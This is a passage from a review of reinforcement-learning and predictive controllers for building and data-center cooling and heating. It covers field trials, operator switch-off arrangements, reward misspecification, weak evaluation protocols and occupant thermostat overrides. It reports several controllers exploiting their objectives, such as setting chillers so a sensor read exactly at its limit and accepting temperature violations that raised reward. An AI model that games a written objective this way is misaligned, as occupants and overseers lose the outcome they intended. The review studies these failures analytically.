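predicted measurement + uncertainty ≤ limit

(for an upper limit). The agent then chose the candidate with the lowest sum of predicted energy use and uncertainty. Suppose the water may not exceed 7.2 °C and there are three candidates:

| Candidate | Predicted power | Warmest water | Outcome |
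|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 ± 5 kW | 7.0 ± 0.4 °C | Over the limit at 7.4 °C |
| B | 410 ± 20 kW | 6.8 ± 0.2 °C | Allowed, score 430 |
| C | 420 ± 5 kW | 6.7 ± 0.1 °C | Allowed, score 425 |

The agent picks C, even though the other two would probably use less power. It explores in 5% of decisions, and uncertainty then counts in a candidate's favor. B would score 390 and C 415, so the agent would be more likely to try B and learn from the result. It would not try A, because the limits also apply when it explores.

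The team wrote rules for the number of chillers running and left the remaining settings to the networks. To prevent short cycling, the plant limited each chiller to turning on and off once every two hours. Because the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, the agent could have turned off a chiller that it would need an hour later.

The networks could also score well on ordinary accuracy measures while ignoring the agent's actions, because Trane's rules had rarely varied some settings and the weather and load were enough to predict energy use well. Such a network is useless for choosing among actions. The researchers wrote dozens of tests based on engineering knowledge, for example that running two chillers at low load should use more energy than running one. They chose models by these tests, even when that made the accuracy score worse. They also stopped training on the records of Trane's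 rules, although these outnumbered the agent's own records by about ten to one.

#### What staff wanted and what nobody had written down

Luo and colleagues report few direct objections from facility staff. The main pressure was time, because the facility manager expected the agent to match the existing rules within a few weeks. At about 300 samples a day, the agent would collect only about 6,000 samples in three weeks. Both the research team and the building management system provider also insisted on being able to switch the agent off if its recommendations made them uncomfortable.

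Staff found it hardest to state what they wanted. A facility manager could tell whether a situation was acceptable when they saw it, but had never needed to list every unacceptable situation in advance. One temperature limit depended on six other values, some measured and some chosen by the manager.

Several mistakes in the list appeared only once the agent was running. At times no action was permitted, because some limits contradicted each other. In other cases the researchers noticed that Trane's rule-based controller had taken actions that the agent would have chosen but was not allowed to take. Some limits on measurements were so tight that both the agent and Trane's controller exceeded them. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to remove the conflicts and relax the limits.

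Nearly all the reported mistakes were limits that were too strict, perhaps partly because these are easier to find. When limits contradict each other, the agent has no permitted action, and someone notices right away. If a limit is missing, the agent uses the extra freedom, and nobody may notice until equipment is damaged or people are harmed.

One of the agent's better strategies depended on a similar gap. The 45 °F limit on water temperature applied to a sensor in the main supply pipe, but the sensors inside the chillers read 2 °F higher. The agent learned to set the chillers to 47 °F so that the main sensor read exactly 45 °F, which saved energy and stayed within the limit as written. If the main sensor had been the faulty one, however, the same behavior would have delivered water warmer than intended.

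### Data centers in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed recent field evidence comes from Zhan and colleagues, who ran an RL controller for more than 2,000 hours during 2024 in a commercial data center that hosts a large Chinese video-sharing site. They used offline RL, which learns from existing records without experimenting on the plant. The records covered 20 months in one server room and 15 months in another.

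Offline RL tends to overestimate the value of actions that are rare in the records, because nothing in the data corrects the error. The team therefore penalized the policy for departing far from recorded actions. They also built some physics into the model, including which sensors are near which cooling units and a requirement that its forward and backward temperature predictions agree.

The reward penalized fan power, water use and heat. For each temperature sensor in a cold aisle, the penalty was proportional to

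ln(1 + exp(T − T_limit))

The penalty is 0.05 at three degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 3.05 at three degrees above it. This encourages the agent to slow down before it reaches the limit, but as a soft constraint it does not guarantee that the agent will stay within the limit. Zhan and colleagues also averaged each command with the previous four to prevent sudden changes.

The data center's operator was also cautious, at first letting the agent control only four of the 10 or 11 cooling units in each room. After those tests went well, the operator let it control six and then all of them. The table gives the cooling units' energy use as a percentage of the servers' energy use.

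| Units under RL control | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.32–4.42% | 6.03–6.04% |
| 4 | 3.62–3.68% | 5.16–5.19% |
| 6 | 3.63% | 5.06% |
| All | 3.40% | 4.85% |

Zhan and colleagues report energy savings of 14 to 21% and observed no violation of the temperature limit. With full control, the agent saved about 1 kWh for every 100 kWh that the servers used. These figures cover the fans and cooling units in the server rooms but not the chillers that supply the cold water. The agent generally ran the fans slower and opened the water valves slightly wider, so it could have shifted some energy use to the chillers. Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in pump speed or water temperature when the agent took over, which is reassuring, but these readings don't measure the chillers' energy use.

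A bigger weakness is that the results for ordinary control come from a few hours on two days in May, while the tests with all units took place in October and November. In a fairer test, the agent ran four units for two weeks in June, and ordinary control ran them for the next two weeks. The agent used less energy at every level of server load, and both kept the cold aisles below 25 °C.

The team also built a small test room with 22 servers, where they could try methods that no operator would allow in a working data center. Two other RL algorithms kept energy use low there but let the cold aisle exceed its limit. Comparing controllers on energy alone would miss such failures, and this risk is probably why operators want to see a controller run a few units before they let it control a whole room.

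Zhang, Yan and colleagues, from Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba, recently reported savings of up to 4.09% for a real data center's cooling system, but they measured this in a digital twin, a simulation calibrated to that site. The twin's average error for the plant's total power was 1.86%, almost half the largest saving. Some of that error should cancel out when the new controller and the baseline run in the same simulation, but a live test could easily give a different number.

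The digital twin shows why it helps to measure the whole plant. The best policy used colder water, which increased the chillers' energy use but saved more energy at the fans and pumps, so the total fell. A test of only the server room would have missed the increase at the chillers, and the policy would have failed a test of only the chillers.

*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, a September 2026 review, identifies a related weakness in the research. Studies often report how accurately a model predicts load or energy use without measuring the resulting savings. Accurate predictions do not imply savings, since a model can predict well while ignoring the agent's actions, as Luo and colleagues' networks could.

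Companies are turning this work into products. According to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*, NTT Data and the air-conditioning maker Daikin planned to start a trial in July 2026 of a system that predicts server temperatures and adjusts the cooling, and they hope to sell it later. NVIDIA's *Manage Liquid-Cooled AI Factories with NVIDIA Mission Control* (2026) describes software that coordinates computing, power and liquid cooling. Liquid cooling adds the risk of leaks, and responding to one may involve the servers as well as the cooling plant. Neither announcement provides evidence of energy savings in regular operation.

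These sources are also a poor guide to how often learned controllers cause trouble. Most come from the people who built or sell the systems, and they report successful tests in more detail than failures. Zhan and colleagues' 2,000 hours without a violation are encouraging, but they cover less than three months, which is too short to show how often a serious fault occurs if it might happen only once in several years.

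### Who can take the plant back

Operators can usually switch the controller off. Google's operators can leave AI control at any time. At Luo and colleagues' sites, conventional rules were in control by default, and the agent took over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control reverted to the rules automatically if the agent exceeded a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action. If someone switched the agent off by hand, Trane had to flip the switch again before it could resume.

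This arrangement is sensible because the conventional rules can run the plant after an unnecessary takeover, and the owner loses only some energy savings, whereas waiting too long could cause an outage. Operators therefore don't need to prove that something is wrong before they act.

However, a takeover does not immediately undo what the agent has done. Luo and colleagues discarded two hours of data after each switch because the previous controller could still be affecting the plant. In an emergency, the conventional rules would likewise start with the water temperatures the agent had left.

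Zhang, Yan and colleagues propose involving people earlier. Their framework simulates each action in the digital twin, and an expert can then approve it, change it or choose a more cautious policy. This could help with trust, which seems to be falling. They cite surveys by the Uptime Institute, a data center advisory organization, in which the share of respondents who trusted AI-based decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. But Google's operators had already found it too laborious to review and carry out recommendations by hand. If a plant's controls act every five minutes, an expert has to approve 288 actions a day and will probably stop reading them carefully. Expert review seems more practical for new policies or unusual actions, as long as the expert can take over at any time.

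An office worker has much less authority than Google's operators, who write the safety limits themselves. Turning up a thermostat changes one setpoint, often within a range someone else chose, and the controller keeps running. The worker normally has no say in the objective or the limits.

In Luo and colleagues' mixed-use building, building managers set the limits, and the companies running the trial could switch the agent off. Shoppers, residents and clinic patients felt the effects of these decisions but could not switch it off. The researchers judged comfort by whether the plant stayed within its limits, so an apartment could have been too warm all afternoon without affecting the results, as long as the water in the pipes was cold enough.

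This difference is partly reasonable, because the operator can see the whole plant and is responsible for it, while one tenant's change to a shared system affects everyone else. But Luo and colleagues let the operating parties stop the agent merely because they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. A tenant who is physically uncomfortable has at least as good a reason to object, and the building could give tenants a quick way to reach someone with access to the switch.

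## When the controller meets its objective and misses the intent

A controller can score well on its written objective and still leave people too hot or too cold. To occupants, this feels the same as a broken sensor or a badly trained controller, but it needs a different repair.

### Four faults that look alike

Suppose someone wants a bedroom at 20 °C and finds it at 17 °C.

| Fault | What happened in the bedroom | Repair |
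|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Discomfort has such a low weight that 17 °C scores better than 20 °C | Change the weight, the comfort band or the formula |
| Wrong measurement | The sensor hangs above a radiator and reads 20 °C | Move or replace the sensor |
| Poor optimization | The objective favors 20 °C and the sensor is right, but the controller hasn't found the settings that achieve it | Improve the model, the solver or the training |
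| Wrong evaluation | The team judges the controller by its energy use alone, so the cold room counts as a success | Judge comfort as well |

A wrong objective is also called reward misspecification. The simulated Brussels house that went unheated at low comfort weights is a pure example, because not heating gave the best score.

One way to tell the faults apart is to use the written objective to score both what the controller did and what people wanted it to do. If the controller's behavior scores better even with accurate measurements, the objective is wrong. If it scores better only with the controller's own readings, the measurement is wrong. If the wanted behavior scores better either way, the controller optimized poorly.

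The controller makes the bedroom cold, and a wrong evaluation leads people to keep it or install it elsewhere. A single case can involve several of these faults.

### An occupied house in Indiana

The best-documented field case is the Indiana house, where Mulayim and colleagues ran MPC and RL for a month each and published the prices in the objective. Over the next 24 hours, the MPC controller minimized

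0.80 max(u) + Σ (0.15 u + w_c |T − T_target|)

where u is the heating system's electric power in each hour, in kilowatts, and T is the indoor temperature. Peak power costs $0.80 per kW and energy costs $0.15 per kWh. Each hour spent one degree away from the occupants' schedule costs w_c dollars. The RL controller's reward had the same form.

The two controllers set the discomfort price w_c differently. Every 12 hours, the MPC controller simulated a range of prices and picked the lowest one that would keep average PPD (predicted dissatisfaction) below 10%. It then multiplied that price by 1.1 for the day and 0.2 for the night. The low night price was a workaround, because the formula penalizes a house for being too warm as well as too cold. At five in the morning the scheduled temperature is still 18 °C, so a full price would penalize preheating for the 20 °C due at six. The RL controller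 used a fixed price of $3, which the researchers chose by hand after simulations.

The table shows the results, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. The baseline is the house's ordinary control at a constant setpoint.

| | Baseline | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Mean PPD | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |
| Energy saved at the same outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.4) |
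| Energy saved after discounting colder rooms | – | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9) |

Mulayim and colleagues calculated the first savings figure by fitting daily energy use against outdoor temperature, and the second by fitting it against the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature. A cooler house has a smaller difference to maintain, so the second method doesn't count the energy saved by keeping the house cooler. The ranking of the two controllers reversed between the methods, although neither method showed a statistically significant difference.

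Quoting only the 20.9% would be misleading, since more than half of that saving seems to have come from colder rooms. But the 8.0% is a little too low, because the baseline kept the house 0.4 °C warmer than the occupants' schedule, which averages 19.5 °C. The occupants had therefore asked for about half of MPC's temperature reduction and a quarter of RL's.

#### Why the house was cold

On one cold day, RL generally kept the house one to two degrees below the schedule. Mulayim and colleagues attribute this to an objective that puts energy ahead of comfort in extreme cold, but their own prices suggest poor optimization. RL used 13.5 kWh less that day than the baseline did on a similar day, which is worth about $2. A 10 kW cut in peak power would have saved only $8 more. At $3 per degree per hour, a full day at one degree below the schedule costs $72, so the written reward strongly favored a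 warmer house.

The RL controller planned with an internal objective that was simpler than the written reward. This objective was made of squared terms, and the controller adjusted their weights to earn more of the written reward. After the initial training on historical data, the internal weight on temperature was close to zero. It rose quickly on the first day, then slowly, and was still rising when the test ended. A longer test might have produced a warmer house with no change to the written reward.

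Measurement probably contributed too. The thermostat didn't use the controller's sensor in the return-air duct and often stopped the heating early, so the house got less heat than the controller had planned.

#### Three complaints

Occupants could fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, and did so three times during the RL test. The first complaint came on the second day, after indoor temperatures had dropped, and is also consistent with poor optimization.

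The other two came on February 13 and 15, when it was −11 °C and 0 °C outside. Both times the setpoint and the measured indoor temperature were 18 °C, matching the occupants' schedule. The discomfort term in the reward was therefore zero while somebody in the house was uncomfortable, and more training could not have fixed this. Either the schedule didn't describe what people wanted then, which makes the objective wrong, or the duct sensor didn't reflect how cold the room felt. Cold walls and windows could explain the complaint at −11 °C, but less convincingly at 0 °C. A sensor in the occupied room that also measured surface temperatures could have helped determine the cause.

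Both controllers also had a hard limit that blocked setpoints below 17 °C. This kept the house from getting dangerously cold but still allowed a setpoint of 18 °C.

The tests covered only one house, with the baseline and MPC data coming from the winter of 2022–23 and the RL data from January and February 2025. After the researchers removed incomplete days, each controller had 23 usable days and the baseline had 65. Three complaints are too few to estimate how often RL would make people uncomfortable, but the case does show that a controller can look best on energy and worst on comfort in the same month.

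### Savings that come from the room next door

The Indiana test covered the whole house, but many tests in larger buildings control one room or floor and report the energy saved there. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) prove in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* that this can badly overstate what the whole building saves.

Suppose a controller lowers the temperature of zone 1 by x degrees in winter, while zone 2 next door stays at its usual temperature. Zone 1 now loses less heat to the outdoors, and it also draws heat from zone 2. The effects on heating power are

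apparent saving in zone 1 = (α₁₀ + α₁₂)x

extra heating in zone 2 = α₁₂x

real saving = α₁₀x

where α₁₀ is the heat that flows between zone 1 and the outdoors for each degree of difference, and α₁₂ is the same quantity for the wall between the zones. To get the real saving in money over a whole test, one multiplies by the price of heat, a, and adds up over time:

real saving = α₁₀ ∫ a(t) [T₁(t) − T̃₁(t)] dt

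T₁ is the temperature under ordinary control and T̃₁ is the temperature under the new controller. This version holds when the price of heat changes slowly and zone 1 starts and ends the test at its usual temperature. Dividing the overestimate by the real saving gives α₁₂/α₁₀, which doesn't depend on the weather or on how far the controller lowers the temperature.

Khabbazi and Kircher illustrate this by simulating a small two-zone building during a five-day cold snap in Indiana. Zone 1 is a corner room with a quarter of the floor area. Its outside walls transfer 45 W per degree of temperature difference, and its inside walls transfer 90 W. Lowering its temperature by one degree therefore appears to save 135 W, but the other zone then needs 90 W more heating.

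| | Ordinary control | New controller in zone 1 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone 1 | $10.17 | $8.34 | $1.83 |
| Zone 2 | $30.49 | $31.70 | −$1.21 |
| Whole building | $40.66 | $40.04 | $0.62 |

A report on zone 1 alone would show a saving of 18%, while the whole building saved 1.5%. The $1.83 overstates the real $0.62 by 195%, close to the 200% given by the formula.

The error is larger in rooms with fewer outside walls. For a square room with the same wall materials and no heat flow through its floor or ceiling, the real saving is a third of the apparent saving if the room has two outside walls and a seventh if it has one. Keeping a room with no outside walls cooler saves the building nothing. Shifting its heating to cheaper hours could still save money, which the full version of the theorem allows for.

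The mistake here is mainly in the evaluation. The simulated controller had to stay within a fixed comfort band, and keeping zone 1 cooler did save the building a little, so a controller that minimized the whole building's cost would probably have behaved similarly. If the objective included a weight on discomfort, the same mistake would make the objective wrong too. The controller would count a saving of 135 W for each degree it lowered zone 1's temperature, when the building saves only 45 W, and would make zone 1 colder than the real saving justifies.

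The theorem assumes that costs are proportional to heat delivered, so it doesn't cover charges for peak demand. It also leaves out savings from running the same equipment more efficiently, so a controller that raises a chiller's efficiency without changing room temperatures could produce real savings even in an interior room. Correcting a reported saving requires the values of α, which are hard to measure, and Khabbazi and Kircher have not yet tested their correction in a real building.

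Researchers noticed heat flow between test rooms and adjacent rooms as early as the 1990s, and some early teams adjusted their experiments for it, but most later work did not. Khabbazi and Kircher consider 80 papers on field tests in commercial buildings. Of these, 46 did not control the whole building, and none of those 46 explicitly accounted for heat from adjacent zones when reporting savings.

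### How far to trust the reported savings

Those 80 papers come from the review by Khabbazi and colleagues, which also covers 24 papers on homes. They conclude that 71% of the 104 papers used test protocols that may give unreliable estimates. These tests controlled a small part of a building, compared the new controller with a simulated baseline, or lasted less than a week.

A simulated baseline is risky because building models are often wrong by about as much as the 10 to 20% that advanced control typically saves. Researchers also tune these models by hand, which can introduce unconscious bias. Short tests can overstate savings because a new controller that lets rooms cool down also draws heat out of the walls and floors. The ordinary controller has to put that heat back after the test, and nobody counts this energy against the new controller. This can account for most of the reported saving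 in a test of two or three days, though the effect is small over a month.

The table compares average energy savings, giving longer tests more weight. Khabbazi and colleagues applied the filters one after another, so each row leaves out most of the tests that failed the filters in the rows above it.

| Protocol | Homes | Commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Measured baseline | 23% | 17% |
| Simulated baseline | 34% | 23% |
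| Whole building | 23% | 13% |
| Part of a building | 25% | 27% |
| At least seven days | 22% | 15% |
| Less than seven days | 57% | 41% |

The gap between whole and partial commercial buildings is statistically significant. The other comparisons are less certain, and the averages for short tests are based on only four tests each. The comparisons also can't prove that the protocol caused the difference, since a team that tests one room may have chosen one with unusually poor controls. Still, the riskier protocol gave the higher saving in all six pairs, which is consistent with riskier protocols inflating the results.

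The remaining 29% of papers report cost savings that average 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings. These are the best available summary figures, but they come from only 12 tests in homes and 6 in commercial buildings. The averages give longer tests more weight, and without that weighting they would be 23% and 21%. Only 9% of all the papers gave confidence intervals for their savings.

The filters also don't check comfort. The Indiana test would pass all three, since it used a measured baseline, controlled the whole house and lasted a month, but its headline saving came partly from colder rooms. Some of the 16% and 13% savings could have the same explanation. It would help if field papers routinely reported savings with and without this effect, as Mulayim and colleagues did.

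### Rewards that favor discomfort

Designers sometimes catch a wrong objective before it affects occupants. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes an RL controller for the chilled-water valves in a hotel. Its reward gives a comfort score a weight of 0.4 and an energy score a weight of 0.6. The comfort score is 0 near the target temperature and falls to a minimum of −1 at two degrees away. The energy score is negative when the unit uses more than a target amount. The team considered adding a bonus for using less than the target, but rejected it because a closed valve would then earn reward while the room overheated.

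Suppose the bonus were one point for each scaled unit of energy below the target, and closing the valve saved one unit. Closing the valve would earn 0.6 for energy and lose 0.4 for comfort, a total of 0.2. Keeping the room comfortable while using exactly the target amount of energy would earn 0. The agent would be right to close the valve under this objective, so more training would not fix the problem.

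Removing the bonus doesn't completely solve the problem. The comfort penalty stops growing at two degrees, so a room five degrees too hot is penalized no more than a room two degrees too hot, while the published formula doesn't cap the energy penalty. A room that needs a lot of cooling could therefore still score better with the valve closed. The reward for the hotel's fan-coil units avoids this because it covers comfort but not energy. The cap also caused trouble in simulation. In one training run, temperatures were more than two degrees off target for 11 to 51% of the time, and in that range the agent couldn't tell from the comfort score which direction was better.

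The controller has run only in shadow mode, in which software records its recommendations without carrying them out, so no hotel guest has experienced any of this.

Manjavacas and colleagues observed a wrong objective in a simulated data center. Their RL agent earned a higher average reward than the rule-based controller, apparently by allowing more temperature violations, which they describe as "ultimately profitable for the agent". The agent ranks first by reward alone, but whether that ranking is right depends entirely on the reward weights, which the team had set by trial.

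Repeating the comparison with other objectives is a partial safeguard. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues mention a simulation study in which Biemann and others checked their findings under different reward functions and weather. If a controller wins under only one set of weights, its advantage is probably due more to the weights than to the controller.

### Measurements that stand in for comfort

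Some studies calculate the comfort term without using indoor temperature. Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026), in *PIRS*, trained an RL agent on five simulated homes with a reward based on predicted mean vote (PMV), a thermal comfort index. The version of the CityLearn benchmark they used does not provide indoor temperature, so they calculated PMV from the outdoor temperature.

The comfort term depends on outdoor temperature, which the agent can't change, so it adds the same amount to the reward whatever the agent does and has no effect on which policy is best. In January it indicates severe cold even if every home is warm. Zaregarizi and Yavari disclose that they substituted outdoor for indoor temperature, and argue that it was the best signal available at every step. They also point out that they used it for all the agents they compared, so the comparison was even. But without indoor temperatures,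 the comparison can't show which agent kept people more comfortable.

*A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for Control of Smart Buildings* (2020) used a closer substitute. Its reward measured how near the temperature of the supply air, which the system blows into the building, was to the occupants' average preferred temperature. The agent can at least influence this quantity, but a sunny meeting room full of people could be much warmer than the supply air, and a person whose preference is far from the average has little effect on the target. The paper doesn't report that anyone was uncomfortable as a result.

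Data from a correct sensor can also mislead a learning controller if the record of the controller's actions is wrong. Network failures interrupted the RL controller in Indiana five times, for about seven days in total. If a setpoint never reaches the thermostat but is logged as sent, a learning controller will misjudge how that setpoint affects the house. An MPC controller with a fixed model recovers as soon as the connection does, but an RL controller may carry the error into its next update. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading each setpoint back from the thermostat before learning from it.

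### Controllers that fail at a sensible objective

Poor optimization can look like a deliberate trade of comfort for energy. In the Berkeley test cell, Guo and colleagues penalized each degree outside the comfort band by 2.5 per step, while energy use in a step rarely exceeded 0.25 kWh, so one degree of discomfort usually counted at least ten times as much as all the energy used in that step. Yet the agent left the chilled water too warm on a hot day, when the objective clearly favored colder water. Guo and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few hot days, that the simulator didn't cover the conditions that arose, or that training had not found the best policy.

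*Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar failure. The researchers updated the agent using only data from after January 15, 2025, and one afternoon it turned the cooling off while the room was above its setpoint. After they retrained it on all their historical data, it kept the temperature close to the upper limit as intended. If a controller keeps learning after installation, an update based on a narrow period can erase something it used to do well.

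Ali and colleagues built the hotel project's simulator by looking up similar moments in the building's records. In those records, the ordinary controls open a valve because a room is hot, so hot rooms and open valves occur together. For some units, the simulator reproduced this pattern without the cooling that an open valve causes. On 26 of 45 units, it also predicted that energy use would fall as the valve opened. An agent trained in this simulator could learn the wrong actions even with a good objective. The team added physical corrections, but eventually dropped the simulator and learned directly from recorded actions and their results.

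Sometimes a controller fails even at its only objective. Zaregarizi and Yavari also trained an agent whose reward depended only on electricity use. It used 20% more electricity than the benchmark's rule-based controller, and two of the agents with additional goals also used less than it did. They had limited training to 50,000 steps, or about six simulated years, which was evidently too little.

### A test too easy to reveal a fault

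*Quantifying the Energy Floor* (Li and Zhang, 2026) describes a benchmark that a controller can win by doing almost nothing. The benchmark uses a simulator calibrated to a real two-story office building in Mountain View, California, and its default test is a mild July day with outdoor temperatures of 15 to 20 °C. The controller sets the temperatures of the heating water and the supply air. Li and Zhang left both at their lowest permitted values all day.

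| Controller | Cost per day | Comfort violations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary schedule | $41.27 | 0% |
| RL, starting from the schedule's records | $37.18 | 0% |
| RL, starting without records | $35.57 | 0% |
| Lowest settings all day | $35.51 | 0% |

The standard RL agent saved 10%, less than the 14% saved by using two fixed numbers. Part of the shortfall came from poor optimization. The agent started with 1,440 recorded steps from a schedule that heated the water to 77 °C during the day, when 37 °C was enough, and training never fully corrected this overheating.

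The bigger problem is that the test can't show how a controller trades comfort against energy on a day when the building stays comfortable with almost no heating. Li and Zhang varied the reward weights, the planning horizon and the inputs in seven ways, and the cost changed by less than 1%, so a controller with a badly wrong objective could have passed.

The test was also too easy to reveal a fault in the objective. The software discounted future rewards twice, by 0.99 and by 0.9 at each five-minute step, for a combined factor of 0.891. Discomfort one hour ahead then counts for 25% of discomfort now, and discomfort two hours ahead for 6%. An agent with such a short horizon has little reason to warm the building before people arrive on a winter morning. On the July day, correcting the discount alone made almost no difference. When Li and Zhang also doubled the weight on comfort, the agent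 started preheating, which the building did not need that day, and the cost rose by 3.6%. They expect the choice of algorithm to matter more in colder weather.

Prediction error can also be a misleading test, as it was for the networks at Luo and colleagues' chiller plants. Some of the models Mulayim and colleagues considered for the Indiana house predicted temperature better than the one they used, but seemed to greatly underestimate the effect of the heating. They chose a model that more closely reproduced the existing controller's actions.

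### Empty rooms, sacrificed rooms and stale air

There seem to be no published reports of a learned controller in an occupied building exploiting an occupancy schedule, leaving one room uncomfortable to save energy in the others, or cutting ventilation. All three are plausible, and people often worry about them. The evidence consists of objectives that would permit such behavior, plus a few simulations and laboratory tests.

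The reward in Li and Zhang's simulator omits comfort whenever a zone is unoccupied, which is reasonable only if the occupancy data are accurate. The agent had no opportunity to exploit this rule in the mild July test.

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) sums temperature violations over eight rooms. This sum has the same weakness as BOPTEST's average over zones. If one bedroom is unusually expensive to heat, an agent that optimizes well may leave it cold. A separate limit for each room would prevent this but would require more energy.

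Ventilation is a more subtle case because saving energy sometimes improves the air. The reward in Guo and colleagues' laboratory test didn't include carbon dioxide. On mild days, the agent opened the outdoor-air damper fully because outdoor air cooled the room with the least energy, and carbon dioxide fell below its level under ordinary control. On a hot day, the same reward favors as little outdoor air as possible. A rule that kept the damper at least 20% open during occupied hours protected the air then. Good air quality in mild weather is therefore weak evidence that the same reward will produce good air quality in hot weather.

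A limit on carbon dioxide protects people more directly, but a controller may let the concentration rise to that limit. In simulations for *A Unified Python Framework for Direct PPO-based Control of AHUs* (2026), one RL controller kept carbon dioxide below 910 parts per million at peak occupancy. Another, with added logic for using outdoor air, held it close to the limit of 1,000. The researchers count this as a success because it avoids unnecessary ventilation. That is fair if 1,000 is acceptable for hours at a time, but the controller misses the intent if whoever set the limit meant it only for occasional peaks.

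A building's total outdoor air supply can be reasonable while one room still gets too little. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026) points out that ventilation needs vary with how many people are in each zone, so a single command can give some zones more outdoor air than they need and a crowded one too little. A carbon dioxide sensor in the shared return duct would measure the mixed air from all the zones and could show an acceptable average.

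The lack of published field cases is only mildly reassuring, because field tests are few and mostly short, and the teams that run them usually built the controller. Many tests also measure temperature in only a few places. To find a sacrificed room, a team would have to measure temperature and carbon dioxide in every room, including when it is scheduled to be empty, and give occupants an easy way to complain.

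## When and why occupants override

Connected thermostats log every change people make, so overrides are the most plentiful evidence of how occupants react to automatic control. Most of this evidence comes from demand response programs, in which a utility raises the cooling setpoint in many homes on a hot afternoon. People can usually change it back, though some lose a payment if they do. The utility's adjustments mostly follow fixed programs, so the results apply to learned controllers only by analogy.

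### How often people override

*A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (Sarran, Gunay and colleagues, 2021) analyzed data from 6,389 North American thermostats in the summer of 2019. A typical demand response event started around 3 p.m. and lasted three hours. People overrode 12.9% of the events.

Other estimates run from 15% to almost 40%. Craig, Vaishnav and Wildstein, in *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response Program*, found that roughly 15% of participants overrode, in a sample of 403 thermostats from Southern California Edison's 2019 program. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* (2023) gives a rate of 35%. Tomat, Vellei and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding patterns of thermostat overrides after demand response events*, report that users "adjusted" 38.5% of 1,509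 events on 990 thermostats, most of them probably in Canada. (They count an event once for each home it reached.)

All four studies used data volunteered by customers of the thermostat maker ecobee, so the brand can't explain the spread in their results. Differences in what the researchers counted explain part of it. Tomat and colleagues counted an event as adjusted if someone changed the setpoint while it was running, or if a manual setting was already in force when it began. In the five events that reached the most homes, only about 13% of the adjusted cases were interruptions, or roughly 4% of all cases in those events.

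The remaining adjusted cases were manual settings from before the event. Tomat and colleagues interpret them as preparation, since customers had a day's notice. Some customers probably did prepare, but someone who always sets the thermostat by hand would leave the same record. The 38.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people objected to an event.

Utilities' own figures may instead understate how often customers opt out. *Beyond Automation* (Bourg, Godinez and colleagues, 2026) points out that utility programs remove customers who often opt out, which lowers the opt-out rate among those who remain.

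### How much saving an override removes

Sarran and colleagues found that the percentage of the expected load reduction lost to overrides was of the same order of magnitude as the override rate. Craig and colleagues calculated a much bigger loss, in which a 15% override rate halved the cooling savings. The loss was smallest in the first hour. By the last hour, the participating homes used more electricity for cooling than they would have without the program.

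The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the saving lost to an override depends on when it happens. Setbacks save less as an event goes on. In *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover*, Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty (2026) report that ordinary four-hour events in a Sacramento program in 2024 saved an average of 1.32 kW per home in the best hour and 0.34 kW in the worst. They attribute the decline partly to overrides and partly to houses warming to the new setpoint, which restarts the air conditioner.

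Suppose that by the last hour each participating home saves 0.4 kW, and that an air conditioner draws 1 kW more than usual while re-cooling a house after an override. If nobody overrides, 100 homes save 40 kW. If 15 have just overridden, the other 85 save 34 kW while the 15 use an extra 15 kW, which leaves 19 kW, less than half the original saving. In the first hour, when each home might save 1.3 kW, the same 15 overrides would remove about a quarter of the saving.

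Overrides also affect how long a load-control event should last. Wildstein, Craig and Vaishnav (2023), in *Participant Overrides Can Halve the Reliability Value of Direct Load Control Programs*, combined recorded overrides with models of households and California's power system. Overrides hardly mattered in a program of one-hour events, but with three- or four-hour events they could reduce the program's contribution to grid reliability by 60%. That figure depends on the models as well as the recorded behavior.

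### How long people wait

Kane and Sharma used data from 27,764 ecobee thermostats to measure the time between a setpoint change and its manual correction. The median time was about 30 minutes for a 2 °F (1.1 °C) correction and about 15 minutes for an 8 °F (4.4 °C) correction. These figures come from their main analysis of about 1,400 single-occupant homes, but the full dataset gave nearly the same times, 29 to 30 minutes and 17 to 18 minutes.

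Kane and Sharma's medians include only corrections that people made within two hours, when motion sensors suggested that someone had been home throughout. The medians leave out people who put up with the change or never noticed it, so it doesn't follow that half of all occupants object within half an hour.

Room temperature alone can't explain the 15-minute figure either. With the heating off and 0 °C outside, the Indiana house from the earlier field test would cool by only about 0.4 °C in 15 minutes, so its occupants would not yet be 4.4 °C too cold. People who make large corrections that quickly have probably seen the new setpoint, heard the equipment stop or learned when the schedule changes. In the single-occupant homes, 24% of the corrections came within 10 minutes, and Kane and Sharma suggest that these occupants noticed or predicted the change.

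More than half of the manual changes replaced a setting the user had made earlier rather than an automated one, so they don't count as overrides in the sense used here. About 40% of manual changes reduced energy use, so a controller that treated every manual change as a demand for more heating or cooling would often be wrong.

A doctoral dissertation from the same university, *Data-driven modeling of dynamic occupant thermostat override behavior for demand response applications*, proposes that discomfort accumulates until a person acts. Each person would have something like a limit in Kelvin-hours, and so would tolerate twice the discomfort for half as long.

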